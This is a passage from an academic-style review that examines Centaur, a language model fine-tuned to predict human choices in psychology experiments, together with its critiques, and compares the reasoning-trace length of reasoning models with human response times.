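The earnings of GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from those of the 67 human players, and all the other models earned less. With the second prompt, DeepSeek and Gemini each earned about seven or eight points more, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Accurate predictions alone therefore do not explain the better scores. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

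The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated programs. GPT-5 adapted to each and did better than the 184 people who played.

To try to identify the process behind the choices, Sohail and colleagues also fitted several formulas to each group's moves in the inspection game, including one for a player who learns only from past rewards and one for a player who considers how their own choices will affect what the opponent expects. The second fitted people's choices best. Fitting the moves is more informative than comparing total scores, because two players can earn the same number of points with different patterns of moves. But the formulas are fitted only to the moves, so a process that none of them describes could have produced the same pattern.

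## Centaur: a model trained to predict human choices

Sohail and colleagues' formulas describe how people play one game, and most theories in psychology are about as narrow. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between risky options but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a single model, Centaur, that could predict people's choices in any experiment researchers can write out as text. Schröder and colleagues included Centaur in their test of reworded moral scenarios.

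### Psych-101 and the training objective

Binz and colleagues built Centaur's training dataset, Psych-101, by converting 160 psychology experiments into text. It contains more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, with one transcript for each participant's whole session. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. The transcript begins with the instructions and then describes every round. In one round, the participant sees a tree with leafiness level 4 and branchiness level 1 in the North garden, presses J to reject it, gets 0 points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50.

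The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript. This training minimizes the same kind of sum as Delphi's:

−Σ log *p*(*c*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the participant's choice at point *t* and *h*ₜ is the transcript up to that point. Delphi received one situation at a time, while Centaur can use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. The sum leaves out the instructions and the descriptions of each round, so Centaur learns to predict only what people chose.

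Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained only small additions called adapters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, and an adapter of the kind they used would add 16,000, or 1.6%. The percentage is smaller in wider layers, and across all of Centaur it is 0.15%.

### Scoring predictions about new people

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. This is the average of −ln *p* over all the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

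Suppose a participant plants one tree and rejects the next. A model that gave these two choices probabilities of 80% and 60% scores −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.6)/2, or about 0.37. A model that guesses gives each choice 50% and scores 0.69. A model that gave them 99% and 10% scores about 1.16, which is worse than guessing, because a confident mistake raises the score sharply.

Centaur averaged 0.44 on the new participants, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. These scores are equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57% respectively. Centaur beat the psychologists' model in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available.

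Each specialised model, however, used one set of parameters, such as a learning speed, for all participants, while Centaur could adapt its predictions to each person using the earlier part of the transcript. Some of its lead may come from this adaptation rather than from a better model of the task.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some experiments alone, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In a gambling game with two options, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8.

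### Altered tasks

A model could predict new people well just because it was trained on data from thousands of others doing the same experiment, so the researchers also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

One was a new version of the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. The participant then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

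| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The result for magic carpets is the most convincing, because the specialised model was designed for this task and still did worse than Centaur. In the gambling game, the specialised model used parameters fitted to a version with two options, and its score of 0.98 is only slightly better than guessing at random among three (ln 3 ≈ 1.10). Centaur's advantage over it there is less impressive, though Centaur also beat Llama by a wide margin.

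The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, guessing would score ln 5, or about 1.61. Centaur's 1.65 would then be an improvement on Llama but no better than chance.

### Claims about brain activity

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They recorded Centaur's internal activity as it processed each person's transcript, then used linear regression on those recordings to predict activity in each brain region. They fitted the regressions on two blocks of scans and tested them on a third. Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, though its training included no brain data. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made the model's internal representations "more aligned with human neural activity".

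The researchers repeated the comparison with scans of five people reading sentences. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). They ran this test mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged the model's match with the scans.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) ask whether Centaur predicts the scans better only because it predicts behaviour better. When someone wins treasure and decides to pick the same ship again, both the win and the decision affect their brain activity. Any model that represents wins and upcoming choices will therefore carry some information about the scans. Orr and colleagues conclude that the match between Centaur and the scans reflects the structure of the task, at Marr's computational level, and gives no information about how the brain carries it out.

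### From "unified model" to a step towards a theory

The abstract of the original preprint, *Centaur*, called the model "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition" and predicted "a disruptive impact on the cognitive sciences". A revised version of *Centaur* (2024) dropped both statements from the abstract but still described the model as "the first foundation model of human cognition". A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.

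The published article describes Centaur as "a foundation model" and treats building a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory. Its conclusion leaves the step from such a model to a theory for future research. Helmholtz Munich's press release was less cautious. Its title, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, makes a claim about how Centaur thinks.

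### Predicting choices without the instructions

Critics soon questioned whether Centaur uses information about the task at all. Habit alone often makes people's choices predictable. Suppose a participant repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model using only this habit would give the actual choice a probability of 80% in four rounds out of five and 20% in the other, for an average score of 0.50. Lower scores are better, so it would beat the specialised models' average of 0.56 without any information about trees, spaceships or rewards.

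Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating the choice history from the information about the task. Centaur beat specialised models in some experiments even without the task information, and did worse than them in others when given the task information but not the choice history. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

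In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four experiments on which Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. With only the choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments. With missing or misleading instructions, it beat them in all four. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

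The choices-only result supports them best, because nothing in that transcript reveals the task. When only the instructions are deleted, the transcript still describes every round, and a reader could work out most of the participant's goal from the trees, key presses and points.

The misleading order is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is trained to predict what participants do, and these participants never received the order. After reading fifty rounds in which someone often presses the other key, a careful human reader would also stop expecting J every time. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcript than with any altered one, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

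### Which parts of the transcript matter

Oh and Gobet (2026) test the same question more broadly in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned 14 smaller models on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants' choices as well as their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur did. They did not test the original Centaur.

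They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli (what the participant saw), feedback (what happened after each choice) and choice history. They then removed information in stages from 27 experiments and tested eight of the models. To mask the stimuli and feedback, they replaced specific details with phrases like "a shape" or "some points" but kept the layout of each round. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model retained:

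*R* = (ln *k* − altered score) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, so ln *k* is the score for guessing. If a model's score in a two-option task worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* is 0.213/0.253, or 0.84. A negative *R* means the model does worse than guessing.

| Information in the transcript | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
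| Choices and layout, with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

The last two versions also included a minimal statement of which responses were possible. Removing the instructions accounted for about an eighth of the total loss, and masking the stimuli and feedback for about three quarters. Oh and Gobet therefore reject both the hypothesis that choice history is enough and the weaker one that the models also use the layout but not the content. Xie and Zhu's finding holds for the two sequential experiments they examined, but not for the average experiment.

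The negative values mean that the models made confident mistakes, since a model that had only lost information could guess and score zero. These mistakes probably arose in part because the masked transcripts were unlike anything in the models' training. The test is good evidence that these models normally use the stimuli and feedback, but it cannot show how well a model trained on choices alone would do. It also cannot show how much the stimuli and feedback each contribute, because it masks them together.

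In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of past rounds. This hardly changed the models' predictions when the task was to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. Each set is independent, so the order should not matter. Shuffling did change the predictions, as it should, in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. A model that always relied on recent choices would have failed the first check.

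### LAPITHS and the two-step task

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether models without Centaur's training could do equally well. LAPITHS is their framework for judging claims that a model is human-like. They gave five general-purpose models a description of the two-step task and a document to consult, then scored the models' predictions of 300 human decisions.

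| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Specialised model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 |

Llama 4 Maverick's score did not differ significantly from Centaur's (*p* ≈ 0.095). Da Pelo and colleagues take this as a sign that Centaur's success is not unique. The comparison is approximate, because they estimated each probability from 150 repeated answers and had no access to Centaur's individual scores.

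A more serious problem is that the document listed which aliens would give treasure in each round, which participants have to discover by choosing. A model with this information will predict people's choices fairly well if people tend to pick the aliens that give treasure. When the researchers removed it, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, about the same as guessing. A description of the task was therefore not enough to match Centaur.

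Da Pelo and colleagues also asked general models to produce activity levels for 14 brain regions after showing them one example. The results correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, while Centaur's highest correlation was about 0.37. However, the first figure measures correlation across regions, whereas Centaur's regressions had to predict how the activity in each region varied during the task. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can get a high correlation across regions by repeating the example in every round, just as a model of moral judgment can get a high correlation by separating good acts from bad ones. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and their result shows that a high correlation across regions is easy to get.

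### The ascription fallacy

The conceptual part of the LAPITHS study holds up better than its experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues warn of an "ascription fallacy", in which someone sees a machine perform like a person and credits it with the process that explains the person's performance. Applied to the two-step task, the argument runs:

1. People make their choices in this task by a certain process.
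2. Centaur's choices match people's.
3. Systems whose choices match use the same process.
4. Therefore, Centaur uses the process that people use.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is false, because different processes can produce the same choices. Suppose a participant takes a ship to its usual planet and wins treasure. Someone who repeats whatever was rewarded will pick the same ship again. So will someone who plans ahead and works out which ship is most likely to return to that planet.

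The two choose differently when the ship makes one of its rare trips to the other planet and the participant wins treasure there. The first person repeats the choice, while the planner switches to the ship that usually goes to that planet. Experiments show that people mix both strategies. Binz and colleagues report that when Centaur did the task alone, some of its sessions followed one strategy, some the other, and some a mixture. This is stronger evidence than a good average score, but Centaur could have done this without planning, by learning from the transcripts that some people switch after a rare trip.

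The third premise would still be doubtful if it said only that systems whose choices match across many varied tasks *probably* use the same process. As with false-belief tests, a match is weak evidence when a different process could also produce it, and Centaur's training rewards matching human choices by any means. Better evidence would come from inside the model, for example from switching off a component and checking whether planning disappears.

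Da Pelo and colleagues go further and argue that Centaur's process differs from the human one. They list four requirements that theories of human learning set for the two-step task. Centaur meets one of them, because it keeps information available between the first choice and the reward. It has no human-like limit on memory, doesn't adjust its parameters after each reward, and has no explicit mechanism for planning. The first two differences are clear from its design. The lack of planning is less certain, because the researchers did not examine Centaur's internal activity, and a network can learn a calculation that nobody built into it.

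### Why prediction is not explanation

Centaur might contribute little to a theory of the mind even if nobody commits the ascription fallacy. Orr and colleagues argue that a theory has to propose mechanisms, and that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

They point out that a real theory rules out some possible results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to recall as time passes. But fine-tuning could fit a language model to invented data with either pattern as readily as to real data. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes critics' related complaint that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. Nothing in Centaur's design corresponds to the limit on human recall that a theory of memory would try to explain.

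The title of Orr and colleagues' article refers to what happens when a prediction fails. The claim that people keep only a few items in mind is wrong if they turn out to keep twenty. If Centaur predicts badly, the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method or any of 70 billion parameters, and the failure doesn't refute any idea about the mind.

They also question whether Centaur does the same tasks as people. In one experiment, participants see a colour flash on a screen and must quickly press a button or hold back. Centaur reads a sentence that names the colour. No one has tested whether people would behave the same way if they were given the text version.

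Critics still see value in the project. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, call Psych-101 a valuable resource, and Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur for practical forecasts of behaviour, such as in disaster response.

### What a good predictor can do for a theory

Oh and Gobet agree that such models are not theories of cognition, but defend them as estimates of the noise ceiling. If a theory of some task scores 0.56 and a fine-tuned model scores 0.44, people's choices contain regularities that the theory misses. Without the model, a psychologist could mistake the theory's remaining errors for randomness. The model's score gives only a lower bound on how predictable the choices are, since a better model might predict more. Part of the gap may come from habits such as repeating the last choice, which a theory of how people weigh rewards may not need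 to explain.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find one such regularity. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe the participants' strategy. Its output suggested that people count positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. A formula based on this idea fitted the data better than the original study's three theories. It scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5.

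The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with *fewer* positive ratings, but with one from a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average. Each positive rating adds

*σw* + (1 − *σ*)

to a product's value, where *w* is 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least, and *σ* is how much the person cares about reliability. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two least reliable experts like product B. A's value is 1 and B's is 2 − 1.625*σ*, so someone with *σ* above about 0.62 will tend to prefer A despite its single positive rating. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read what it claims about people.

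This answers the objection that a model without mechanisms cannot help to build a theory. Centaur itself is still not the theory, because the explanation is in the formula. The researchers tested the formula on the same data in which they had found the pattern, so it still needs to be tested on new participants.

Centaur's success on altered tasks is the best evidence against the claim that it exploits shortcuts. A model that had memorized transcripts about spaceships would have struggled with magic carpets. More general shortcuts are harder to rule out, because a tendency to repeat rewarded choices would work equally well with spaceships, carpets or a third option. This success also does not save the ascription argument, since a process unlike the human one could carry over to new tasks too.

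The evidence from less familiar tasks is mixed. When Oh and Gobet tested their 14 models on 18 new experiments, only three models did better than the best model without any fine-tuning. Larger models did better, which favours Centaur, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a clear failure by Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, made far more errors than people when it sorted the cards alone, often because it stuck to an old rule. A specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur, so a noise ceiling estimated with Centaur would have been too low for this test.

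## Reasoning length and human response time

Psychologists often record how long a person takes over a choice as well as what the person chooses. Binz and colleagues used nearly four million response times as a further test of Centaur. They relied on Hick's law, by which response time rises in a straight line with the entropy of a choice:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each option. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, while two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.47 bits. People should therefore take longer to choose between the equally likely options. Entropies calculated from Centaur's probabilities predicted response times better than those from Llama or from the psychologists' models.

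Centaur does about as much computation for a difficult choice as for an obvious one, because it predicts the choice without writing anything out first. Reasoning models write intermediate steps, and write far more for some problems than for others. Researchers can therefore compare how much a model writes with how long people take, which gives some evidence about the process as well as the answer.

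### Response time as a measure of effort

Most people add 42 and 36 faster than 47 and 38, because the second sum involves carrying a ten. Psychologists use response time as a measure of effort because extra mental steps take time. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) cites experiments in which people consistently responded more slowly when they had more information to process or a more complex set of options.

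Response time also includes reading the question and pressing a key, and some people rush through online surveys or stop paying attention. Averaging over many people reduces the effect of individual lapses, but everyone takes longer to read a longer question. In Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the length of a question correlated with response time at 0.67. Longer questions might also lead a model to write more, so the two measures could correlate without any link to difficulty. A partial correlation removes the part that length accounts for:

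*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

Suppose the amount a model writes correlates with human response time at 0.60 and with question length at 0.50, and response time correlates with question length at 0.67. The partial correlation between the amount written and response time, controlling for question length, is then about 0.41.

Response time in seconds is a poor measure for models because it depends on the hardware. Researchers instead count the tokens a model produces. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word.

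### Seven kinds of task

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared models' reasoning length with human response time on seven kinds of task. These were arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (such as working out who is tallest from a series of comparisons), intuitive reasoning about short vignettes, and visual puzzles. In the puzzles, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other models gave similar results.

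Within each task, models tended to write longer reasoning for the problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 and averaged 0.57, so reasoning length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in response time in a typical task (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Between tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic needed the least time and the fewest tokens, and the visual puzzles needed the most of both.

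The correlations within tasks are a better test than the correlation of 0.97 across tasks, which is based on only seven pairs of averages. With so few points, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to above 0.99. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, which raises the correlation, just as including both very good and very bad acts raises correlations between moral ratings.

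According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers see the match as one way in which reasoning models "are thinking like humans". They said it does not mean the models recreate human intelligence, and they still want to know whether the models represent information as the brain does.

### A bird and a car

*PNAS*, which published the study, later printed three critical letters, each with a reply. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarizes the exchange.

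Marin Dujmović objected that correlated behaviour does not show a shared mechanism, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. A bird and a car both take longer to travel farther, so their journey times over a hundred routes would correlate strongly, even though flying and driving work quite differently.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the correspondence is an empirical fact worth explaining, and that they were not claiming people and models use the same mechanism. They said the correspondence lies in how a system divides its effort among problems, not in which steps it carries out. This avoids the ascription fallacy but makes the finding more modest than "thinking like humans" suggests. The bird and the car have similar journey times because distance affects both. Similarly, a problem that requires more steps may take more effort for anything that solves problems step by step.

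### Does the writing measure effort?

Yueqing Hu (not the Hu of the robot example) questioned whether written reasoning measures effort, suggesting it might be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. *Performative Thinking?*, a 2025 study that trained models from scratch to test the link between trace length and difficulty, calls that link "brittle". Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared models' written reasoning with what their internal activity indicated about the final answer. The two often didn't match, especially early in the reasoning on easier tasks, but turning points in the text, such as "Wait", tended to occur when the model was genuinely uncertain.

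De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a model's reasoning can reflect a problem's difficulty even if the reasoning doesn't accurately record how the model reached its answer. People's response times are informative even though their spoken accounts of how they solved a problem aren't always accurate. De Varda had told MIT News that a model's written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

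Padding distorts this kind of comparison less than one might expect. Suppose an easy problem takes 50 tokens of useful work and 150 of padding, while a hard one takes 900 and 100. The hard problem takes 18 times as much useful work but only 5 times as many tokens in total, so the totals understate the difference but still rank the problems correctly. Padding would be a serious problem if it varied enough to change the ranking, or if it increased with something unrelated to difficulty.

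A better measure than reasoning length may be possible. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measured effort inside the network instead of counting tokens, and found that this reflected accuracy more reliably than length did. Arthur suggests comparing a measure of this kind with human response times.

### Long answers to 2 + 2

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues objected that the original evidence was only correlational. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found that this hardly affected its accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned how much text to produce for each kind of problem, rather than adjusting their effort to what the problem requires.

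The reply was that trace length is related to accuracy and does rise with a problem's complexity. A long answer to 2 + 2 shows only that a model writes some minimum amount even for the easiest sum, just as a person needs some time to read the sum and press a key.

A later study by Hu and others suggests that models do more than copy the length of worked examples. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate the written reasoning of a "teacher" model. The average correlation between reasoning length and people's response times was 0.64 for the teachers and 0.34 for the students. If copying long examples for hard problems were enough, the two correlations should have been about the same. The teachers had learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, so this kind of training seems to strengthen the correspondence. Imitation may still explain part of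 it, since the students' correlation was well above zero.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang then tested whether the effort setting affects the match with people. They gave six of the seven tasks, all but the visual puzzles, to GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high effort. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every setting, and the average correlation within tasks barely changed. They conclude that training determines how a model distributes its effort, and that the setting only limits the total.

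This is weak evidence, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. For arithmetic, they used almost the same number of tokens on average at low and high effort. Hu and Wang explain that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, as the data were only about 2.4 times as probable if the setting had no effect as if it had one.

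Even if high effort had lengthened the traces, the correlation might not have changed, because Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of token counts and response times. Doubling the length of every trace, for example, would have raised the logarithm of every token count by the same amount and left the correlation unchanged.

Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, sums of two and three numbers, and one-digit and two-digit numbers. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that produced similar text. A sum with more numbers or digits also gives a model more to copy out, so carrying is the best test of difficulty. People were clearly slower at sums with carrying when the numbers were written as digits, but not when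 they were written as words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts had the same pattern, while the smaller model's didn't clearly increase in either format.

### Opposite patterns on the same puzzle

The same problems can take longer for both people and models, even if the two differ in when they persist. In an invented example, half of the attempts at each puzzle succeed.

| Puzzle | People, solved | People, failed | People, average | Model, solved | Model, failed | Model, average |
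|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 s | 30 s | 40 s | 300 tokens | 500 tokens | 400 tokens |
| B | 90 s | 70 s | 80 s | 700 tokens | 900 tokens | 800 tokens |
| C | 130 s | 110 s | 120 s | 1,100 tokens | 1,300 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

Across the three puzzles, people's average response time correlates perfectly with the model's average reasoning length (*r* = 1). But the averages don't show that, on every puzzle, people take 20 seconds longer when they succeed, while the model writes 200 tokens more when it fails.

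Combining attempts at different puzzles can also be misleading. Suppose people solve 80% of attempts at A, 50% at B and 20% at C, with the same times as before. Their successful attempts average 74 seconds and their failed ones 86. Failures look slower overall, although they are faster on every puzzle, because most of them are on the puzzle that takes longest. Researchers therefore have to compare attempts at the same puzzle.

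In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), Han-yu Wang (not Hu's co-author) compared models' reasoning length with human response times, using data that de Varda and colleagues released. On the visual puzzles, models tended to write more for the puzzles that took people longer, though the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

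Some people probably gave up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid. The slowest quarter had a median of 79, so other people worked hard and still failed. The models used words of hesitation such as "wait" and "actually" more often in failed attempts, even after Wang accounted for length.

Wang explains how such a difference could arise with a rule for when further work is worthwhile:

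E[*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)] > *κ*

The left side is how much one more step is expected to improve the value of the best available answer, and *κ* is the cost of that step. A person who sees no promising idea will stop, however hard the puzzle is. A model may continue because its training has made another step seem worthwhile, or because it was rewarded for longer answers for other reasons.

The data cannot establish this explanation. They do not identify the participants, so the human pattern might arise because careful people are both slower and more often right. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the data compare models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it, not repeated attempts by one model. Wang proposes running the same model many times with randomly assigned token limits. If accuracy rose with the limit, long failed attempts could be part of a strategy that works well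 on average.

The contrast also depends on the task. Intuitive reasoning showed a similar pattern, but the difference between people's successful and failed attempts was not statistically significant. In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but each model made only five to eight errors on that task, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

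### Explaining everyday events

Arthur's study is closer to common sense. In abductive reasoning, a person looks for the best explanation of incomplete evidence, such as rain as the reason for wet grass. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the later observation is "They had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. A model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are difficult, but the form of these questions doesn't indicate how hard they are.

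The 120 participants each answered 40 items. After Arthur controlled for question length, the correlations between response time and trace length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest, and its trace lengths accounted for about 35% of the variation in response time that any predictor could explain, given the noise in the human data. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when asked to think step by step. This was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so a model may not need reasoning training for its trace lengths to correspond somewhat to human response times.

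Averaging over repeated runs raised the correlation, much as averaging over people does. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 with 25 runs at a setting that allowed some randomness.

People and models also tended to miss the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes such shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the problems instead of recalling memorized answers. But some of these errors may be reasonable answers, because when people choose the gold label no more often than chance, the label may be wrong or the item ambiguous, as Palta and colleagues found with other commonsense benchmarks.

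The correspondence does not extend to every kind of judgment. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on tasks with made-up words and found no general correspondence between token counts and human effort, although token counts for one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, tended to rise with effort.

### Choosing between offensive posts

Davidson used a task with no correct answer. In the United States, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The posts varied in slurs, topic, author, replies and number of likes. People could decide by the slur alone when one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other, but they had to consider the other details when both posts had the same slur or neither had one.

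People took about 31% longer when the two posts matched in this way, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. Because Davidson set the difficulty in advance and assigned pairs at random, this is evidence that making the choice harder increases both human response time and the length of a model's reasoning. That partly answers the objection about correlation without causation, though it doesn't show that the extra writing improves a model's decisions.

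The strength of the correlation depended on how Davidson grouped the decisions.

| Decisions averaged by | Groups | Correlation with response time | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, topics and authors' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

For single decisions, the correlation between trace length and response time was only 0.15 to 0.19. One person's response time on one pair is very noisy, and Davidson estimates that even a predictor based on the main effects of all the varied features would reach only about 0.26. Averaging removes much of this noise, but that doesn't fully explain why the correlation is higher for averages, because it stayed near 0.15 to 0.19 when Davidson put the pairs into random groups. Trace length is therefore a good guide to which kinds of decision people find hard, but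 it doesn't predict well how long one person will take over one pair.

Davidson suggests using long traces to pick out cases for human moderators. On the fifth of pairs with each model's shortest traces, the model and the person made the same choice 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On the fifth with the longest traces, they agreed only 51% to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But only one person judged each pair, so a disagreement could mean that the model differs from most people or that people are divided.
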